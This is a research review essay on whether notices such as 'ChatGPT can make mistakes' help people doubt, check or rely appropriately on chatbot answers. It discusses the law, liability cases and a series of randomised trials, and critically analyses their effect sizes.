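European law doesn't require AI error notices. Article 50 of the AI Act only covers disclosing that something is AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) summarises it as requiring companies to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable. A chatbot could meet the first duty by saying it is an AI, without mentioning that it can make mistakes.

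Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company that posts a notice also advertises the product, and that the advertising may remove the doubt the notice is supposed to create. The US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive AI claims in 2024, and DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence.

If the law doesn't require notices, one obvious reason to have them is protection against lawsuits. AI companies' terms of service also suggest this motive. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes Anthropic's terms, under which people use the service "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK", and OpenAI's, which state that output may not accurately reflect "real people, places, or facts". In October 2025, OpenAI changed its usage policies on legal and medical advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as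 Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes the change as mostly one of wording, and part of OpenAI's effort to protect itself. Some lawyers celebrated the change as a ban, but ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked.

It is uncertain how much legal protection error notices give companies. In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot misled a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's arguments that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

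A page with the right answer helps a customer more than a line about possible mistakes, so a company in Air Canada's position probably couldn't rely on a notice to avoid liability. But the tribunal handles small claims, and the airline was answering questions about its own fares. The tenant's position is weaker because the chatbot's maker has nothing to do with the deposit and the tenant has accepted terms that put the risk on the user. Courts may still hold AI companies liable, though. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports a ruling against Google itself.

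After a lawyer filed court papers in 2023 citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, many people argued, according to Willison, that the lawyer should have read the warning on the page. Courts in several countries have since penalised lawyers for the same mistake, treating it as a failure to verify rather than an excusable fault in the tool. One public database listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by 14 May 2026. Lawyers have a strong motive to check and know how to do it, so these cases suggest that awareness and a standing notice are often not enough, though nobody knows how many other lawyers the notice stopped from making the same mistake.

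### The case for one short line

None of the companies seems to have published a full defence of the short universal notice, but there is a good one to make.

A one-sentence notice serves every user and every answer, and Blanchard and colleagues count general warnings among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt. TechMagic's *Disclaimer message*, a guide for designers, adds that a notice is especially useful for new or casual users, who may assume a confident answer was looked up in a reliable database.

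A fixed notice at least covers every topic, whereas warnings generated by the model can leave gaps. In the audit by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo included warnings in its answers about mental health but almost never in those about drug interactions.

The strongest argument for showing the notice on every answer is that this doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors. OpenAI tells users on its help page that "confidence isn't reliability". If a chatbot showed a notice only when its confidence was low, its confident errors would carry no notice. The tenant might then take the missing notice as a sign that the deadline could be relied on, much as readers in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments found unlabelled headlines slightly more believable.

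The notice is easy for the company to provide, but it leaves the work of checking to users. Some people in Kelley and colleagues' survey said that checking defeats the purpose of a tool they use to save time. Kelley and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, advise against showing vague warnings with every prompt, but still want companies to state clearly that AI makes mistakes. They think new users may need the reminder more often than regular ones. A company could arrange that fairly easily, since it knows how long each account has existed.

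## Randomised tests of the standard AI error notice

Since 2024, several teams have randomly assigned people to see an AI error notice or not. The two trials that used ChatGPT's notice found no effect on people's decisions. Three other trials, each with a different wording, had more encouraging results, but all were small or uncertain.

The trials are hard to compare because they measured different things. In a June 2026 review of research on people's responses to AI errors, Blanchard and colleagues separate four things that studies often run together:

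- Doubting means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking.
- Checking means comparing the answer with another source.
- Checking successfully means finding the error, if there is one.
- Relying means letting the answer affect a decision.

Any of these can happen without the others. The tenant could doubt the 30-day deadline and never look it up, or look it up on a website with the same mistake. The tenant could also ignore the chatbot's answer without checking anything.

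All 18 studies in the main table of Blanchard and colleagues' review examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. So if a notice doesn't change reliance, we usually can't tell which step failed. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. For AI error notices, that conclusion is based on only three trials, and the review leaves out two others with more favourable results.

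### ChatGPT's notice after a misleading article

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the exact words "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They had ChatGPT write a one-sided, 529-word case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. The 603 American adults in their first experiment formed six groups of about 100:

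- A control group read an unrelated article about a retiring radio host.
- One group read the misleading article under a human author's name.
- One group read it under ChatGPT's name.
- One group read it under ChatGPT's name and then saw the one-line notice.
- One group first read a 174-word passage about why AI text can be biased or false, then the article under ChatGPT's name.
- One group first read a passage praising AI, then the article under ChatGPT's name.

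After a one-minute word puzzle, people rated how much they agreed with seven statements, one of which was that lower taxes on corporations and high earners "would ultimately benefit all of society". They also rated how much they trusted AI-generated content.

The misleading article increased agreement with these statements, whether people thought a human or ChatGPT had written it. The notice made no significant difference to agreement or trust.

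Spearing and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors to look for evidence that the notice had no effect. For reliance on the article, the Bayes factor was 5.78, meaning the data were 5.78 times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. This counts as moderate evidence of no effect. For trust, the Bayes factor was only 1.57, which is close to no evidence either way.

Even the result for reliance is compatible with a modest benefit. The reported test statistics imply that the article raised agreement by about 0.64 standard deviations on its own and 0.58 when the notice followed it, a reduction of about 10%. With groups of this size, the notice's true effect could range from slightly increasing the article's effect to cutting it by about half.

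The 174-word passage lowered trust in AI in general by about 0.43 standard deviations, but it removed only about 11% of the AI-written article's effect on agreement. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people knew too little about trickle-down economics to find the flaws in the article's argument.

### Adding a correction

The second experiment, with 620 people, did not include the one-line notice. It used a new article containing invented experts and statistics, and a longer passage, of 301 words, warning that AI tools can make up such evidence. After the article, some people also read a 77-word debunking, which stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of trickle-down economics.

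The table shows how far agreement was above the control group's in each experiment, again worked out from the test statistics.

| What people read | Agreement above control (standard deviations) | Share of the article's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Article only | 0.64 | – |
| Article, then one-line notice | 0.58 | 10% |
| 174-word passage, then article | 0.57 | 11% |
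| *Second experiment* | | |
| Article only | 0.85 | – |
| 301-word passage, then article | 0.60 | 30% |
| Article, then debunking | 0.48 | 43% |
| Passage, article, then debunking | 0.20 | 76% |

The debunking significantly reduced reliance on the article. The longer warning again lowered trust in AI, but its effect on reliance could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The difference between the warning and the debunking could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that debunking works better than a long warning.

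Only the combination lowered agreement to a level not significantly different from the control group's. About a quarter of the effect remained in the averages, and a Bayes factor of 2.11 is weak evidence that the true remainder is zero, so Spearing and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as eliminating the article's influence.

Later papers sometimes confuse the notice with the passage. Blanchard and colleagues, for example, argue that disclaimers and labels do little, and cite as evidence that the passage did not reduce reliance. But the passage was a short lesson on how AI goes wrong, while the notice was seven words long. The passage also lowered trust, whereas the notice did not measurably lower it. Spearing and colleagues tested the notice itself on one group of about 100 people.

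The experiment was also a hard test of a notice meant to make people check important information. Whether tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone is partly a political question that nobody could settle with a quick search, whereas a deadline is much easier to look up. No participant read an accurate ChatGPT article about economics, so the experiment can't show whether either warning helped people tell accurate AI text from inaccurate.

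### Medical students and ambiguous cases

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the same line on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three patient descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that always argued for the other diagnosis, after which they could change their answer. Half the students saw the notice prominently displayed with the feedback.

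Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59.

That interval is too wide to support the paper's title. If 15.3% of diagnoses change without a notice, an odds ratio of 0.46 would mean that about 8% change with one, and a ratio of 2.59 would mean about 32%. The trial could therefore have missed an effect that halved the number of changes or doubled it.

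The students also relied little on ChatGPT to begin with, rejecting its advice about 85% of the time even without a notice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that a warning could hardly lower it further. If so, the trial is evidence about sceptical users with some training in the subject, and a notice might still affect people who trust chatbots more.

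Kıyak and colleagues support their explanation with a measure called weight of advice, which is 0 when people ignore advice and 1 when they adopt it completely. The students' average was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because a student choosing between two diagnoses can't move part of the way towards the advice, so the 0.15 is the share of diagnoses that changed.

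The larger problem is that the cases were deliberately ambiguous. Each description included signs of both diagnoses, so neither switching nor refusing to switch was clearly correct. The test therefore could not have shown whether a notice made students better at rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice.

One result hinted that the notice made students think more. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the unwarned students. This difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.059).

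### A reminder at the end of the answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for decisions. In the study, 400 American adults recruited online each answered two difficult logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They first answered by themselves, then read advice written by GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice at random, so that it was often wrong.

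For about 100 of these people, every piece of advice ended with the same sentence. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", followed by an explanation that the chatbot might lack the full context. Unlike ChatGPT's usual notice, this reminder was part of the answer and was written in the first person, with the chatbot as the speaker.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. They divided the share of helpful advice people followed by the share of unhelpful advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often, and a higher ratio means better judgement.

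| Law-school questions | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful advice followed | 66% | 71% |
| Unhelpful advice followed | 56% | 44% |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 |

People who saw the reminder followed bad advice less and good advice slightly more, which looks like appropriate reliance rather than general scepticism. Their confidence also rose less after following bad advice than after following good advice, a difference that did not appear in the group without the reminder.

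The evidence is thin, however. The improvement in the ratio was only just significant (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues tested two other interventions on the same questions and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Correcting for the three interventions alone would require a p-value below about 0.017. The reminder also did not significantly change how many questions people finally got right.

The result did not hold for the jars. People counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. By that measure, the reminder reduced the use of helpful advice from 80% to 74% and of unhelpful advice from 61% to 53%. The ratio of helpful to unhelpful advice use barely changed, from 1.32 to 1.38 (p = 0.4). This looks more like general scepticism, although neither drop was significant on its own.

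One possible reason is that people could reread the argument in the law questions to check the chatbot's reasoning, whereas nobody could count the hidden jellybeans in a photograph. If so, a reminder helps when people can find the answer with the material in front of them. But Bo and colleagues did not set out to test this explanation, and the difference between the tasks may be due to chance.

This early result comes from people who saw the reminder only four times, so it can't show whether the effect would last once people got used to the reminder. Asking participants for a first answer may also have made them think harder than the tenant would.

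### A chatbot tutor in a university course

Two of the same researchers had already tried a similarly worded reminder in a classroom. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues report that in March and April 2024 they gave students in a Canadian databases course a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment, which 199 of them completed. For half of the students, they instructed the tutor to end each reply with a warning about its limitations, in varying words such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

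The students first answered a difficult question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. The tutor was bad at this question. On average, students' marks fell by 0.10 out of 1 after they consulted it, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

Students who saw the warnings lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for the others. The paper concludes that the disclaimers improved performance, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Warned students also changed slightly fewer of their answers (1.04 against 1.26), a difference that could easily be due to chance. They wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words against 22 (p = 0.03), perhaps because they were explaining their problem more carefully or questioning the tutor's replies.

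Because the tutor's advice did more harm than good, any warning that made students use it less would have raised their scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether the warning improved students' judgement or only made them more sceptical in general. The instruction to add a warning may also have changed other parts of the tutor's replies, in which case the two groups received slightly different advice.

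The students' comments are discouraging for anyone who hopes users will check for mistakes themselves. None of the students mentioned the warnings. They asked instead for citations, accuracy figures or a guarantee from their professor, and one wanted the tutor to be responsible for any mistakes.

The reminders in these two experiments were at the end of the answer itself, whereas ChatGPT's notice is outside the answer. This might explain why the reminders did better. But the experiments also differed from Spearing and colleagues' in task, audience and wording, and nobody seems to have tested the same wording in both positions.

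### Warnings about hallucinated answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a general notice can improve judgement. In the study, 419 American participants each read 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were correct, six contained minor fabrications ("hallucinations") and six contained major ones. In one example, the correct colour was white. The minor fabrication changed it to "pale violet", and the major one changed it to neon green and added a secret kept by space agencies.

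Half of the participants saw a close copy of ChatGPT's 2023 notice with every answer. Everyone rated how accurate the answers were.

| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in both kinds of false answer and left belief in correct answers unchanged. The sample was large enough that the study is unlikely to have missed a fall of more than about 0.08 points for correct answers. The general warning in Clayton and colleagues' experiment on news headlines did worse, lowering belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones.

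The topic may explain some of the difference. Nahar and colleagues avoided politics, and their participants may have known enough about everyday questions to recognise a strange answer when a warning made them think about it. According to Spearing and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Kreps and colleagues found that a disclaimer's effect on a political story depended on the reader's party. It made Democrats doubt a story only if it suited their politics, and Republicans only if it didn't suit theirs.

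The improvement was small. Participants recognised 25% of the minor fabrications as inaccurate without the warning and 32% with it. For major fabrications, the figures were 48% and 57%. If a chatbot gives 5 wrong answers in every 100, all with minor errors, a gain of this size would help a reader recognise about one more error in every 300 answers.

The setting also made errors unusually easy to look for. Two-thirds of the answers were false, and a question about accuracy followed each one. All participants, including those who saw no warning label, knew beforehand that some texts might contain hallucinations. The experiment therefore tested what repeated reminders add to a single advance notice. Repeated reminders might do more for people who have had no such notice, or less for people who aren't already looking for mistakes.

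Warned participants clicked "dislike" more often on false answers, but the warning did not significantly change how often they clicked "like" or "share".

*Always Check Important Information!* reports less favourable results from three experiments on AI-written scientific texts. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference. Longer disclaimers raised credibility ratings, whether they described AI's strengths or its limitations. The result for limitations fits the suggestion that people can take an admission of weakness as a sign of honesty. But these ratings measure how the texts and their authors seemed to readers, who may still check a text they find credible.

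Telling people directly to be sceptical may work no better. In experiments by Peters and Scharlau (2025), people classified shapes or judged whether pictures were real, with advice from an AI that became less reliable during the task. TRR 318, the German research centre behind the work, reports that telling people to question every piece of advice did not help and tended to make their performance worse. People noticed the AI's growing errors and trusted it less, and their trust did not fully recover when its advice improved. The tasks involved images rather than chatbot answers, so this is only indirect evidence about error notices.

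### What the newest trials add

A limited search for trials from the second half of 2026 found only one direct test of a notice, *The Transparency Trap*, which had the 52 participants and non-significant results described earlier. The paper attributes "overconfidence" to disclaimers in its title, but this claim is based mainly on comments, such as one participant's remark that the notice made the AI seem aware of its limits. Average trust in the AI texts was fairly high, at 3.84 out of 5, but that figure combines texts with and without a notice, so it can't show that the notice increased trust.

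*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) provides more useful evidence, although it did not test a notice. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. Some got an assistant that always argued for the right answer, and others one that always argued for a wrong answer.

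When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, people did not learn to distrust the inaccurate assistant, even after several conversations in which it was always wrong. It persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one.

The researchers had told the assistants to argue for their answers, so these assistants were more insistent than an ordinary chatbot. Even so, the result suggests that people often can't judge an AI's accuracy from its conversation alone and need to check its answers.

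### Nobody measured the checking

ChatGPT's notice gives one instruction, which is to check. None of the main trials recorded whether people looked anything up.

| Trial | Measure of doubt | Record of checking | Measure of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading article | Trust in AI | None | Agreement with the article's claims |
| Medical students | None | None | Changes of diagnosis |
| Law questions and jars | Confidence and ratings of the advice | None | Changes of answer |
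| Classroom tutor | Trust in the tutor | None | Changes of answer and marks |
| Hallucinated answers | Accuracy rating of each answer | None | None |

In the trial with law questions and jars, Bo and colleagues asked people not to use outside sources, so those reminded to verify the advice weren't supposed to look it up. This rule makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes the most obvious way for a notice to help. The classroom students could compare the tutor's answers with their lecture slides, but the researchers didn't record how often they did.

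*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people check chatbot answers as a routine, whether or not they trust the chatbot, much as a careful writer spellchecks a page that is probably fine. The paper says earlier research has not tested this directly. If this is true, a notice could encourage checking without making people more suspicious, and the non-significant result for trust in Spearing and colleagues' experiment would not be evidence that the notice failed to increase checking.

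Researchers could easily add the missing measurement by giving people a task like the tenant's letter, letting them use the web, planting an error in some of the chatbot's answers and logging every search. They could then see whether the notice led to more searches, whether those searches concerned the planted error or some harmless detail, and which deadline people put in the letter.

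## Experiments on more specific AI warnings

Red print helped witnesses a great deal when it marked the test questions that a false account had affected. The experimenters could mark those questions because they had planted the errors themselves. An AI company rarely knows which of its chatbot's answers are wrong, so any warning more specific than the standard notice has to rely on something else, such as the kinds of mistake chatbots tend to make, the model's own doubts or a link to another source.

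### Cards that explain the risks

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the usual notice with a more thorough explanation in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group of 116 people got only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other four groups (384 people) first went through a series of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it briefly and gave an example of a chatbot answering a health question badly. Two of these groups read about the risks of language models in general, and two about risks specific to health. One group of each kind also got cards on how the models work, for instance why it is hard to trace where a statement came from.

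Everybody then watched five prepared conversations about health, on subjects from diabetes to loneliness, and answered questions about using chatbots for health information.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Notice only | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use them | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered it by 0.26 more than the general ones, although the general cards also used health examples. Explaining how the models work made no significant difference (p = 0.071). People's confidence about when to use a chatbot fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, although Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to raise it.

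The cards lowered trust, but the researchers didn't test whether people could spot errors, so the cards may have produced only general scepticism rather than better judgement. The passage about AI that Spearing and colleagues tested also lowered trust, but it made little difference to how far people relied on a misleading article. The comparison also favours the cards, because the other participants had just spent several minutes thinking about what can go wrong, while the notice group skipped that stage. Every group saw a notice, so the experiment can't show whether the notice itself had any effect.

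In the notice group, the people who scored lowest on a two-question quiz about language models were the most confident about when to use one. The cards lowered confidence among low scorers and raised it among people who scored higher. Both changes seem desirable, but they largely cancel out in the average, which makes the overall result for confidence look more disappointing than it is. This analysis was exploratory, but its p-value of 0.001 is low enough to remain significant after a correction for the number of similar tests.

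After reading the cards, many people wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. One person had thought some of the example answers were fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them", but nobody would point out the wrong deadline to the tenant.

Cards might be more useful before people ask a question. They made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to an ordinary web search for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition, but had no clear effect for the other three uses, which included companionship. A tenant who had seen a card about local law might go straight to a government website. A company could write such cards once, without knowing which answers are wrong. However, users would have to read them, and the experiment measured their effect only once, immediately afterwards.

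### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer, and people pay close attention to such phrases when they have little else to go on. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the words that introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences between phrases mean little.

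Real AI answers usually come with reasons and links, which can outweigh an opening phrase. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested expressions of doubt in answers that included both. They asked 404 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", depending on the group.

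| Correct final answers | AI was right | AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| AI answers, no doubts | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| AI answers, first-person doubts | 90% | 48% | 73% |
| AI answers, impersonal doubts | 89% | 40% | 68% |

The group in the first row got no AI answers, so its first two columns refer to the questions that the AI got right and wrong for the other groups.

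First-person doubts raised overall accuracy by about 9 points. The smaller gain from impersonal doubts could be due to chance. The first two columns come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that the doubts helped people reject wrong answers without leading them to reject right ones. People without the AI still did best overall, which isn't surprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

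Unlike the trials of the standard notice, this one recorded some checking. In the group whose AI expressed first-person doubts, people reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. But people who got no AI answers searched 93% of the time, compared with 19% for people whose AI never expressed doubt. Seeing an AI answer reduced searching far more than expressions of doubt increased it. These figures are self-reported, and the doubts did not significantly increase searching across all the questions.

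The experiment also gives some evidence on whether marking only some answers makes the unmarked ones more believable, as Pennycook and colleagues found with headlines. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group gave the right answer 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a doubt. Seeing doubts on some answers may have made them more careful with the rest. The impersonal group also scored 33%, so seeing doubts on other answers neither helped nor hurt them when the AI was wrong.

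The system's first-person expressions of doubt reduced people's willingness to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company that tested this on its own users might well decide to keep its chatbot sounding confident.

Kim and colleagues added the expressions of doubt at random, so people could not use them to tell whether an answer was wrong. Within the first-person group, a doubt raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 93% to 89% when the AI was right. At those rates, random doubts improve overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of the answers are wrong. If only 5% were wrong, they would lower accuracy on the doubted answers by about 3 points. For doubts to help when a chatbot is usually right, it needs to express them mostly when it is wrong.

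### Whether the model's doubts match its errors

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers give some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, but users normally don't see it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this confidence with the judgement of people who saw only the model's written explanation. The 301 participants each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right. For trivia questions with short written answers, the researchers measured the model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer was true.

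The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, the measure of discernment that Higham recommends. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers of its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The explanations gave readers little information about how confident the models were. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

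Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write versions of each explanation that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". These words strongly affected readers' estimates. To see what would happen if the words matched the model's confidence, the researchers analysed only the judgements in which they happened to match. In these, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

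A summary by the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence, but no participant used a system that worked this way. The selection is a reasonable substitute, because each question appeared about equally often with each wording. But it can't show whether people would learn over time to trust expressions of doubt that match the model's confidence, or start to ignore them.

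The matching also didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions, which covered specialist subjects. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer to those questions was right 39% of the time. They had reason to doubt the model's answer but no better one to replace it with. The people guessing how many jellybeans there were in Bo and colleagues' experiment had the same problem. The tenant is better off, because he or she can look up the right deadline on a website.

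Even with an area of 0.75, many errors go unflagged. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 5 of them wrong, and its uncertainty follows the same bell curves as in the earlier example of a suspicious reader, which gave an area of 0.76. The company can choose how uncertain the model must be before an answer gets a flag.

| Which answers the user checks | Answers checked | Errors among them (average) |
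|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers, strict threshold | 8 | 1.5 |
| Flagged answers, loose threshold | 33 | 3.5 |
| A random third | 33 | 1.6 |

With either threshold, checking flagged answers is much better than checking at random. But the strict threshold leaves more than two-thirds of the errors unflagged, probably including the tenant's deadline. The loose one flags a third of all answers, and about nine in ten of those are right, so users could soon learn to ignore the flags.

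It is also hard to get a model to express its confidence accurately in words. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which models often wrote "obviously" or "I'm not sure" without being asked, but these phrases were a poor guide to accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, companies train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed answers, which can be more convincing than they should be. Second, a model that has committed to an answer may tend to produce text that supports it. To get around this, they had to query the model twice, first to measure its confidence and then to have it write an explanation to match.

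These models are all old, and their results may not hold for the chatbots of 2026. A company would need to measure how well each new model's confidence predicts its errors on the kinds of questions its users ask. It would also need to flag individual statements. The tenant's answer is four paragraphs long and contains one wrong number, so "I'm not sure, but" at the top would cast doubt on all four paragraphs.

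### Known weak spots

A company that can't tell which answers are wrong may still know which kinds of question its model handles badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether telling people this helps. They recruited 225 people online for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Within each task, one group worked alone, one got an AI's suggestions, and one got the same suggestions with a description of the AI's weak spots.

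The researchers made up the AI's output so they could control its mistakes. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary items but only 40% or 20% of items in two difficult categories, such as very short reviews or pairs of similar woodpeckers. They told everyone with the AI that it was 90% accurate, a kind of general warning with a number. The third group also saw a line on each difficult item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

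People with the descriptions did better than people working alone on the reviews (95% interval 6 to 22 points) and on the birds (0 to 16 points). On the satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate, the descriptions made no clear difference. But the comparison that matters for a warning is with people who had the AI without the descriptions, and people with the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than that group in any of the three tasks. With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

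The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two species apart quite well, but people who saw the AI's wrong suggestions often accepted them. The descriptions prevented this, apparently because people already knew enough and only needed a reason to use that knowledge.

With the fake reviews, the descriptions didn't help on the difficult items. This is odd because a review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right about a certain type only 20% of the time, anyone who always chooses the opposite will be right 80% of the time. Participants don't seem to have thought of this. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions didn't make it clear enough what to do. They recommend that descriptions be short, suggest an action and cover only common or serious failures.

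They also found signs that people given descriptions relied more on the AI for the ordinary items, which was sensible because it was right on 95% of them. This would be harmful if the list of weak spots were incomplete, since people could take a missing description as a sign that the AI was reliable.

For the tenant, a line such as "Often wrong about local legal deadlines" would be much better than "Check important info", because it points to one number in the answer. To write such a line, a company would have to test its chatbot subject by subject and repeat the tests for every new model. This is more work for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject than for a program that labels birds, but a company could start with a few subjects where errors are common and do serious harm.

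### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources make it easier to follow the advice to check an AI's answers, though they aren't warnings themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, along with prepared answers from a fictional chatbot. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

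| Correct final answers | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 17% |
| With links | 73% | 32% |
| With an explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people follow the chatbot more whether it was right or wrong. Links made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as appropriate reliance requires. But most of the benefit on wrong answers disappeared when the answer also included an explanation, which chatbots nearly always give.

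Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. This comparison was not randomised, and the people who clicked may have been more careful. They also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so less reliable ones would probably help less.

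Some people also took the mere presence of links as a sign that the answer was reliable. Among people who saw a wrong answer without an explanation, average confidence in their final answer was 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without them. The tenant could therefore feel reassured by links without opening them.

Contradictions within an answer are another clue that it may be wrong. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contained one. For instance, the chatbot claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. People gave the right answer 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it didn't. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier for some other reason. Even when the explanation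 contradicted itself, about 70% of people accepted the chatbot's answer.

Kim and colleagues suggest that companies could highlight such contradictions. Software could in principle find some of them without having the right answer to check against, which makes this one of the cheaper options. Highlighting them would not help with the tenant's answer, which gives a single deadline and does not contradict itself.

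### Feedback and training

People might learn from experience when to doubt a chatbot, without any warning. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a consistently wrong assistant only when they got feedback, but those experiments also included a general warning.

In the first two experiments, students discussed four questions with an assistant that was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On a fifth question, the assistant always argued against the student's first answer. In the first experiment, 123 students were told the correct answer at the end of each conversation. In the second, 128 students got no such feedback.

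| Assistant's record so far | Persuaded on the fifth question, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

All of these students had read a general warning that the advisor "may not always be correct", with an instruction to think critically. Without feedback, they still found the worst assistant as persuasive as the best one, even after it had been wrong in four conversations in a row. Because every student saw the warning, the experiment can't rule out that the warning helped a little, but it clearly didn't teach students to tell a good assistant from a bad one.

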